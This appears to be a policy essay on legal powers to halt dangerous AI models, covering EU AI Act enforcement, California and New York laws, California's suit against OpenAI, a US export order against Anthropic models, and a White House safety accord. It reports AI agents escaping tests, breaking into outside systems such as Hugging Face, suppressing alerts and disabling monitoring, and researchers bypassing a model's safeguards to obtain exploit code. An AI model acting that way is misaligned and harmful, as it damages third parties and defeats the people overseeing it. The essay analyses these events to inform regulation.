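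The Commission has an easier question to answer than the developer does, though. It decides whether a model is powerful enough to need extra rules, but not, at that point, whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or whether its safeguards are good enough for it to be sold. All the leading models probably need the extra rules, including ones that nobody thinks are too dangerous to release.

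The developer is the first to judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. The EU's AI Act requires it to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. One way to show compliance is to follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers who sign the Code's safety and security chapter write a safety framework, define their own levels of risk, and promise to go ahead with a model only if they find the risk acceptable. They send the framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI, and normally let independent evaluators test the model.

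*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code. They also committed to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when a risk stops being acceptable, which is close to what they had already promised in their own frameworks. The Code adds a reader with legal powers, who can ask to see what the public versions leave out.

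### What the Commission can do about a wrong verdict

Developers have had to follow these rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, lists the powers that took effect that day. The Commission can demand documents and information, evaluate a model and demand access to do so, require changes, and fine the developer.

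The Commission can evaluate a model without the developer's permission, which METR needs. *Article 94*, a page on the Act by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, quotes a passage under which the AI Office should be able to have independent experts evaluate models on its behalf. An organisation like METR could then have a legal right of access to a model without being chosen by the developer.

*Article 93* contains the power to stop a model. The Commission may ask a developer to:

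- take steps to comply with its basic duties;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
- "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

Before requesting these measures, the AI Office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the developer. A developer that refuses a request risks a fine. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can contest the Commission's fine before the EU's judges, who may cancel, reduce or increase it.

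A fine of this size might not deter a large developer by itself. In the earlier example of a company that would gain $2 billion by releasing a dangerous model, a fine of 3 per cent of turnover would cancel the gain only if its turnover exceeded about $67 billion, even if the Commission were certain to catch the company and impose the maximum. Losing the European market would probably hurt more, but even a full recall would leave the developer free to sell the same model elsewhere and to train its successor.

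### Models that nobody has released

It is unclear whether the Commission can stop a model that is still in testing. The question became urgent after the summer's incidents, in which models escaped from tests, rather than products harming customers. Google reported a similar case in September, in which a Gemini model got into the systems of three companies, partly by guessing credentials.

The Commission told Joana Soares that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. This does not settle what the Commission can do if a developer neglects that duty before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, pointed out to Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing something on the market. He saw no consensus on how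 the AI Office's powers apply to models that have not yet been placed on the market.

The wording of Article 93 supports his doubt. The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn or recalled can't apply to one that was never on sale. Its power to require a developer to reduce risk might work better, since that part does not mention the market, but the Commission would first have to evaluate the model and find serious cause for concern. The requirement might also come too late. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a developer can reply that it has fixed the fault, or has shut the model down and moved to another. He wanted regulators to clarify which safeguards they could demand, and suggested cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has solved the safety problems.

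### Has Europe used its powers?

So far, the Commission is publicly known to have used only the mildest of its enforcement powers, the request for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their special duties.

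Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they prevent people, or AI itself, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. If a developer does not answer, the Commission can repeat the demand and then fine the developer. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

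Virkkunen would not say in August which developers had received the safety questions. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing the same report, adds that the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. Unlike an ordinary reader of a system card, who can only complain about thin evidence, the Commission can insist on more.

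The Commission still has to find out about incidents. According to Soares, the Commission admitted that OpenAI had not filed a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software for programmers. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. The AI Office has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may help.

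It also needs people who can understand the answers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, so the unit could run several such studies at once if its staff were as skilled and developers cooperated. It could not examine every version of every model before release. Benifei thought the office had the legal powers it needed but lacked political backing, resources and expertise.

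Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute wrote that "information requests on their own are not enough to enforce the AI Act". He is right, but four months is a short time to judge a regulator, and the Commission did not yet have the evidence it would have needed to start by recalling a model.

### When a provider can declare itself harmless

The Act applies different rules to a second group of systems, those built for uses it lists as high-risk, such as choosing whom to hire or deciding who gets a loan. Under Article 6, a company that sells a system for a listed use can decide that its product is not high-risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human's decision. The company must record its reasons and show them to the authorities if asked. It cannot use this exception if its system profiles individual people.

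Under Article 52, the developer of a powerful model sends its argument that the model is harmless to the Commission, which can reject it. Under Article 6, the company accepts its own argument and carries on unless a national authority happens to check. The difference in stakes is a reasonable excuse for the looser rule. There are also only a few frontier developers, while many companies sell hiring software, and reading every claim in advance would take an enormous staff.

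National authorities can still reopen the classification afterwards. For persistent paperwork failures, such as missing technical documents, the European Commission's summary of *Article 83* lists powers to restrict, prohibit, recall or withdraw a high-risk system. But by March 2026, only eight EU countries had reportedly told the Commission about the central contact point each was supposed to set up by August 2025.

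The question also won't arise for some time, because in 2026 the EU amended the Act with a package called the AI Omnibus, which postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), some now start in December 2027, and those for AI inside products that other laws already regulate start in August 2028.

### California and New York: keep your own promises

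California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which most people call SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a developer must:

- publish a safety framework, including how it sets thresholds for catastrophic abilities, and follow it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model;
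- tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days;
- regularly send the same office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use;
- refrain from punishing employees who report a serious danger to the public.

The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It leaves the developer to decide which abilities make a model capable of causing one, and how likely a catastrophe must be before the developer has to stop. The developer can change these decisions as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law allows changes like Anthropic's rewording of CB-2 in May 2026.

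SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to break its own published rules. Before 2026, a company that did so mainly risked criticism. Now California's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation, either for breaking its rules or for making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That is a small sum for a frontier developer, but a public lawsuit would be embarrassing.

The same rule may discourage developers from promising much. Less than two months after SB 53 made such promises enforceable, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. It gave other reasons, which were plausible. But a company's lawyers will generally prefer a vague framework to an exact one if the state can sue the company for not following it.

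New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is similar. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes when she signed it that December, and the amended law omits the ban. From 1 January 2027, developers will have to publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours, much faster than California requires. Under the amended law, a court can judge whether a developer did what it had said it would do, but the ban would also have let a court disagree with the developer about whether a model was safe enough.

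### Trust but verify

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. They argue that acting too early may lock in bad rules, because AI changes so fast, but that people may get hurt if legislators wait. In their view, SB 53 addresses both risks by letting developers, who have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices, while requiring them to disclose their evidence and giving officials a way to check it. Future laws can then use what the officials learn.

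This is a good argument for a first law, but the next dangerous model may arrive before the better-informed second law does. Singer and colleagues write that California should not stop at SB 53, and that it needs more people who can evaluate models, better reports of serious incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research.

They also argue that much depends on which companies California applies the law to, how detailed a framework it requires, and how its officials sort through the incidents that developers report. Under SB 53, for example, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A break-in by an AI agent that injures nobody may not count, unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could reasonably have wondered whether it had to report something like the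 Hugging Face attack, even though that attack was a clear warning.

Few people could do the checking, and they move between employers. One of the Carnegie study's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another writer went to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The study discloses these moves, and none of them is improper. But California will compete for staff with the companies it wants to check, as METR already does.

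Writing for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors". SB 53 partly does this by requiring developers to send officials summaries of the risks from internal use. But officials who find a summary alarming cannot order the developer to stop using the model.

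### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and asked the court to order the company to change how it develops and tests models. SB 53 does not let officials order such changes by themselves.

The suit, in San Francisco Superior Court, relies on two older kinds of law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains that the state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that a public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community shares. The main allegations are these:

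- About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, after OpenAI had ignored warning signs.
- OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices.
- OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but publicly disclosed only 27.

Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, quotes the state as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". The California Attorney General's Office argues in its announcement of the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public should not have to pay to protect itself against OpenAI's experiments.

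OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that, according to a company spokesman, OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July, among other steps. Google's and Anthropic's incidents suggest that the problem is common. That is only a partial defence, because a factory can be a nuisance even if the factory next door pollutes too. But if the problem is common, a judge may have to decide what a careful developer would have done differently.

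A court could decide the deception claim more easily than the nuisance claim. To decide whether OpenAI misled people, it can compare what the company said with what it knew, without judging how dangerous the models are. To find a nuisance, it would have to decide that the testing itself endangered the public, and to end the nuisance it would have to say which safeguards are enough. It would then be reviewing the same judgement that OpenAI makes under its own framework.

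A court has one advantage over the European Commission, because Bonta does not have to show that OpenAI had put anything on the market. Nuisance law can apply when a company's experiments endanger its neighbours, even if it never sells the result, so a judge could restrict the testing of unreleased models.

California also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and to give up any profits from the practices. The two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, would each pay a fixed penalty of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, they would pay $400,000 together. It could instead count each misled customer as a violation, which would make the total far higher. Either way, the order to change OpenAI's practices is likely to matter most.

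Boone notes that Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less, but California's complaint is partly that OpenAI disclosed too little, and a company that hides incidents risks a worse case later. A legal duty to report incidents, if they were defined broadly enough, would reduce the temptation to withhold information, because a company could not gain an advantage by disclosing less than its rivals.

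The case was less than three weeks old at the start of December, and California had not yet proved any of its allegations. But laws not written for AI have halted an AI product before. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data because of privacy concerns, and the company took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks. OpenAI restored the service after making changes.

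### What liability can and cannot do

Most lawsuits against developers concern harm to users. According to Boone, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. Florida sued first, in June, and its complaint cites the suicide of a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, and a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Individuals are also suing, including a 49-year-old woman who says that long conversations with ChatGPT made her severely ill, as Redmond (2026) reports in *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*.

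If such plaintiffs win, developers will pay for more of the harm their models cause. Florida is also trying to make Sam Altman pay personally. That could affect release decisions more than a larger claim against the company would, because executives make those decisions but shareholders pay the company's damages. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, on top of damages and profits.

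Lawsuits can also bring out evidence, because courts can force a company to hand over documents and can question its staff under oath. METR could do neither at Anthropic. A judge may keep trade secrets from the public, but the developer does not decide alone what stays secret.

For the dangers that safety frameworks cover, liability is much weaker. Someone usually has to suffer harm first and then prove what caused it. Proof may be possible when there are records of what ChatGPT wrote to a user. It would be harder after an epidemic if nobody knew who had made the virus or which model had helped. Winning damages also takes years, and the developer may release many more models in that time.

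A developer may also argue that it never meant to release the model. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software. Gori told Soares that a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. If an AI escapes from a test, the question is whether the developer need only say it didn't want this to happen, or whether courts should ask what it did to prevent the escape. If saying so were enough, developers would have the best defence in the cases where they had lost control. Asking about prevention would make developers keep records of their precautions and give the people who run the tests an argument for more time.

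An order to stop avoids some of these problems because a judge can issue it before the worst harm occurs. But the judge needs proof of a serious danger, and the company holds the best evidence. California could describe the Hugging Face attack to a court, but a state that only suspected Anthropic of misjudging CB-2 would have had much less evidence to present.

### China: the government looks first

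China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require some developers to go to the government before launch. The provider of a public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, this works much like a licence for public chatbots.

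In China, as in California, the developer runs the tests, but the Chinese government wrote the standard. Its technical guidance sets a minimum of 2,000 test questions on 31 kinds of risk, and a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should not answer. xAI chose nearly the same refusal threshold for its own biology and chemistry test, but a Chinese developer cannot lower the government's threshold when a model falls short.

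The listed risks mainly concern content, such as attacks on the political system, discrimination and false information, so a model could pass and still be very good at hacking. The measures also exclude models that a company does not offer to the public, including those it uses internally. And they show why opponents of government approval are worried. An official who can block a chatbot for helping terrorists can also block it for criticising the government, and developers will train their models to avoid such criticism.

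### Who can stop what

The table compares the laws and the California case as they stood at the start of December 2026.

| Law or case | Who decides that a model or use is dangerous | Who checks | Can an outsider order a halt? | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable models | The Commission decides which models need extra rules; the developer first judges whether the risk is acceptable | The AI Office, with outside experts if it wants them | Yes, on the EU market; doubtful for models still in testing | Requests for information |
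| EU AI Act, listed uses | The provider | National authorities | Yes | Most rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | The developer | The Office of Emergency Services reads reports; the attorney general can sue | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | State officials | No | Starts in January 2027 |
| California v. OpenAI | A court, if it reaches the nuisance claim | The court, using evidence it can compel | Yes, including for testing | Filed on 16 November; no judgment |
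| China's filing rule | The developer, using the government's tests | The Cyberspace Administration | Yes, before public launch | Routine for public chatbots |

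## Can the US government stop a model?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its two newest models, three days after their release. The department had no law designed for dangerous AI, so it used export controls, the rules that keep sensitive technology from foreign armies and spies. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until 1 July.

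### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. The researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, the version for the general public, and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #173* that officials called Amodei, who explained why he saw no need to withdraw the model. The officials complained that he was not taking the problem seriously enough.

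Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, then sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied both in the United States and abroad, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for Americans too.

Anthropic obeyed the directive but disagreed with it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other companies' models could find them too. Anthropic also doubted that any developer could make a model completely resistant to the kind of trick used in the demonstration.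 It wrote that recalling every model with a narrow weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. It also said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic wanted to put the model back on sale, so it was not a neutral source, but the department could easily have contradicted a statement about its own testers. If the statement is accurate, the department recalled a model whose safeguards its own experts thought were good.

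On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

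Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Mowshowitz had predicted that no real fix was possible, because a model that can repair insecure code must be able to find its flaws. He thought Anthropic could block such requests only by making the model worse at coding. He was partly right, since the new classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

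### Is using a model an export?

Commerce relied on two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the government place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it tell a particular company that it needs a licence for an export that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for that concern, but found no precedent for a licence requirement covering all foreigners worldwide.

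It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked the power to regulate it.

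The Commerce Department's best argument may be that a rival can train its own model on a large number of Fable's answers, so selling access gives away some of the technology. The essay's counterargument is that export rules treat finished software differently from its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the code from the software. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department lifted the order a week later, leaving little for a court to overturn.

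Even if the order was lawful, export controls are a poor tool for stopping a dangerous model. They restrict foreigners, and Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. Anthropic has since given itself the right to check users' identities, which Mowshowitz thought might be preparation for such orders. With such checks, a similar order could leave a model on sale throughout the United States. The June order also allowed Anthropic's American staff to keep using the models and training their successors, so it did little to reduce the danger of a model misbehaving inside the company.

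### A review that developers can decline

Ten days before the Fable order, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a federal review of models before release. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* and BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describe its main steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency develop a classified test of hacking ability. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
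2. Developers work with the government to determine whether a model they are building has reached that threshold.
3. The government gets up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners.
4. Those partners get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The agencies had until 1 August to work out the details, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

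This procedure is the first in the United States in which somebody other than the developer sets a threshold and tests models against it. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass, but also prevents outside scientists from criticising it. The test covers only hacking, so a model that could help design a biological virus might never reach the threshold.

The review cannot end in a ban, so a developer may release a model even if the government finds it dangerous. Some officials had compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new drugs before companies can sell them, but the signed order expressly rules out "mandatory governmental licensing" of models, as Tech Policy Press noted.

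Developers may find it hard to refuse even a voluntary government request. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request and gave officials the partners' names. Altman wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". But OpenAI had just seen the government take a rival's best model off the market, so it had good reason to agree. Ropes & Gray (2026) described the review as "voluntary in form". The government's influence depended partly on developers' fear of an export order that might not survive in court.

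### The White House Accord

On 29 September, after a summer of break-ins by AI models, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build models, did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that each company should have:

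1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from entering computer systems they were not meant to enter.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

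The Accord covers more than the executive order because it applies during training and is not limited to hacking. But all the reports go to the company's own board, and no outsider can order a halt. The Accord has no legal penalties either. Trump called it "morally binding" and thought AI companies should police themselves. A company that signed the Accord and then ignored it might still face a lawsuit for misleading the public, like California's against OpenAI.

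Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The Accord leaves open the possibility of making its measures law later.

Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force's first action followed an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The task force warned companies that it would not tolerate late reports of such incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the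 government should handle AI. The task force commissioned a report on the risks but did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

On 3 December, the six companies agreed to deadlines, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
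| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

These dates make it easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor is any good. The companies choose their own auditors, who have no deadline to finish. The auditors will judge the controls against internal standards that the companies write. A company that follows weak standards perfectly could then truthfully announce that it had passed.

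### Should an outsider be able to block a release?

Anthropic published proposals for federal policy in the week of the Fable order, and Amodei wrote an essay on the subject that month. Both favoured giving an outside judge the power to block a release. OpenAI also made a proposal in June, but its evaluator would not have that power. The proposals compare with the existing arrangements as follows:

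| Arrangement | Who judges besides the developer | Can they block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls, as used in June | The Commerce Department | Yes, for foreign users, if the courts accept its reading of the law |
| Federal review before release | The NSA and other agencies | No |
| White House Accord | An auditor the developer hires | No |
| Anthropic's proposal | The government | Yes |
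| OpenAI's June proposal | An outside evaluator | No |

Anthropic repeated its support for a power to block unsafe releases on the day the government took Fable 5 away. It asked for a process set out in law that would be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected that it had not received written reasons, that it had seen little evidence, and that nobody had told it in advance what standard Fable 5 had to meet. These specific objections help answer a sceptic who might say that it is easy to support such a power in general and then object to its first use. In Locke's terms, the Commerce Department had the power to carry out a sentence, but no known law about how resistant a model must be to misuse.

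An evaluator that can't block a model can still influence its developer by publishing its findings. In the earlier example of a model with a 5 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the developer expected to gain $1 billion from releasing it, while society expected to lose $40 billion. Bad publicity would stop that release only if it cost the developer more than $1 billion. A regulator with the power to block the model could stop the release even if it remained profitable.

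It could also make expensive mistakes. Suppose another model looks the same to the regulator but has only a 0.1 per cent chance of causing the disaster. Releasing it would bring $10 billion of benefits and $1 billion of expected harm, so blocking it permanently would cost society $9 billion. If the regulator assigns probability q to the model being the dangerous one, it should block when 40q > 9(1 − q), or when q is above about 18 per cent.

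The numbers are invented, but they show why a regulator should sometimes block a model it thinks is probably safe. Stopping a safe model for three weeks does much less harm than banning it, so a regulator can reasonably order a temporary block on weaker evidence. The Fable order would be easier to defend if it had expired automatically unless Commerce produced evidence to justify extending it.

A power to block would also address the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping its pledge to pause. If the same rule applied to every developer, a careful one would not lose customers to a careless one. Amodei made a similar case in November. But a rule that covers only releases would still let developers race to train more capable models and use them internally.

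### Capture, China and competence

Sacks has made the best-known objection to Anthropic's campaign for regulation. In October 2025, he accused the company of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies can afford lawyers, tests and delays that would ruin a small competitor. They also employ most of the experts, so a regulator may have to ask them what the rules should be.

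Some of what Anthropic offered after the Fable order supports this worry. It promised technical staff to work alongside government evaluators, computing power for government tests, and evaluations that the government could "apply across the field". It also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are tricks that get around a model's safeguards. The government probably needs this help, but an agency that uses one developer's tests may come to treat that developer's products as the standard for everyone else's.

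Regulatory capture is less convincing as an argument for not regulating the companies. Under the Accord that Sacks praised, six of the industry's richest companies will meet regularly to set AI safety standards. They could write standards that suit themselves without having to influence a regulator. A law could also exempt small companies, as California's main requirements do, which would protect newcomers better than a standard written by their largest competitors.

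The second objection is that American rules would help China. Gordon Goldstein, a writer on technology and security, argues in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that the American lead comes mainly from better access to computing power and might not last. He thinks a worldwide pause isn't achievable without China's participation. If American developers stopped for a year and Chinese developers did not, the lead might disappear.

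This is a strong argument against a long halt to American training, but a weaker one against blocking a release, because a developer can continue its research while it keeps a model off the market. Releasing a powerful hacking tool worldwide could also help Chinese spies, as the Commerce Department feared in June. But blocking a release may lead foreign customers who fear losing access overnight to turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones. Some European lawmakers called Washington's control over Fable 5 a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI.

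Government reviewers may also be too slow or know too little. Goldstein writes that companies release advanced models about every four months on average. A 90-day review would take up about three-quarters of that time, and a 30-day review about a quarter. Developers could reasonably complain if their models were nearly out of date when the review ended.

In the Fable case, however, the government acted very quickly. The problem was that it did not explain its decision. It had skilled people, and before the launch Anthropic had worked with the US government and others to test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. If Commerce had published what its own testers thought of the Amazon report, outsiders could have judged whether the order was a sensible precaution. More experts will not improve the government's decisions if officials can ignore their advice without giving a reason.

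### The government's own stake

A government may care a great deal about whether developers build and release a model, even though it earns no share of the sales. The US government uses these models and wants American companies to stay ahead. Basu writes that Trump increasingly sees American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. On the day he signed the Accord, Trump introduced a website that uses AI to help people find federal services.

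Security agencies have a more direct interest. Goldstein cites reports from June that Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the NSA to work on offensive cyber operations. The NSA also helps to run the secret test of whether a model is dangerously good at hacking. Few organisations know more about hacking. But an agency that might want a powerful hacking model for its own work is helping to decide how much hacking ability counts as dangerous.

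Officials may also favour or punish particular companies. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) notes that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March. Three months later, the government took Anthropic's best models offline over a weakness that, according to Anthropic, other models shared. It also asked OpenAI to limit its next models, so Anthropic was not the only company affected. Nothing in the public record shows that the order was retaliation. But the government gave no reasons for it, so it will be hard to persuade people that the order was justified, and many of Anthropic's supporters will suspect retaliation.

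The terms of Fable's return were also ambiguous. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests. In AI research, alignment usually means that a model does what its developers or users intend, but a government could use the word to mean that a model serves its foreign policy. The first users to get Mythos 5 back were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. That was a reasonable choice for public safety, but it is also what one would expect from a government that wanted the best tools for its own side.

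Anthropic wants the law to define the government's role, with the same rules for every frontier developer and a "durable, transparent process" for government involvement in releases. Equal rules would make it harder to single out one company, and published reasons would help courts notice if officials had done so. Neither would remove the government's own interest in having powerful models. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by giving the decision to an agency that does not use the models for intelligence or military work, and letting the NSA advise it. CAISI might be a candidate, although its parent department also promotes American business.

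Supporters of federal control can reply that anyone who could judge a model has some stake in the decision, and that a government at least answers to voters and courts. Its interests also differ from a developer's. If a company wants to sell a hacking model to everyone and the government wants to keep it from foreign spies, each will check the other to some extent, much as Madison hoped competing interests would.

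That works better for releases than for training. A government that wants to stay ahead of China and a developer that wants to stay ahead of its rivals both have reasons to keep building more powerful models, and may want to use them in secret. The Super Intelligence Force is unlikely to counter these incentives by itself. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building the system through which companies will report their models' misbehaviour.

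## What happened when other industries judged their own products?

Each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord will choose its own outside auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had worked under a similar arrangement for 13 years when four economists tested whether the auditors told the truth. Aircraft makers have also judged their own products, under a powerful regulator. In the 1970s, biologists halted some of their own experiments before any regulator asked them to.

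### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory in the later study hired and paid a private firm to audit it. The firm visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent its report to the factory and the state regulator. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban firms that filed false reports.

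The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported. A reputation for leniency also brought auditors business, because a factory that disliked one auditor's report could hire another.

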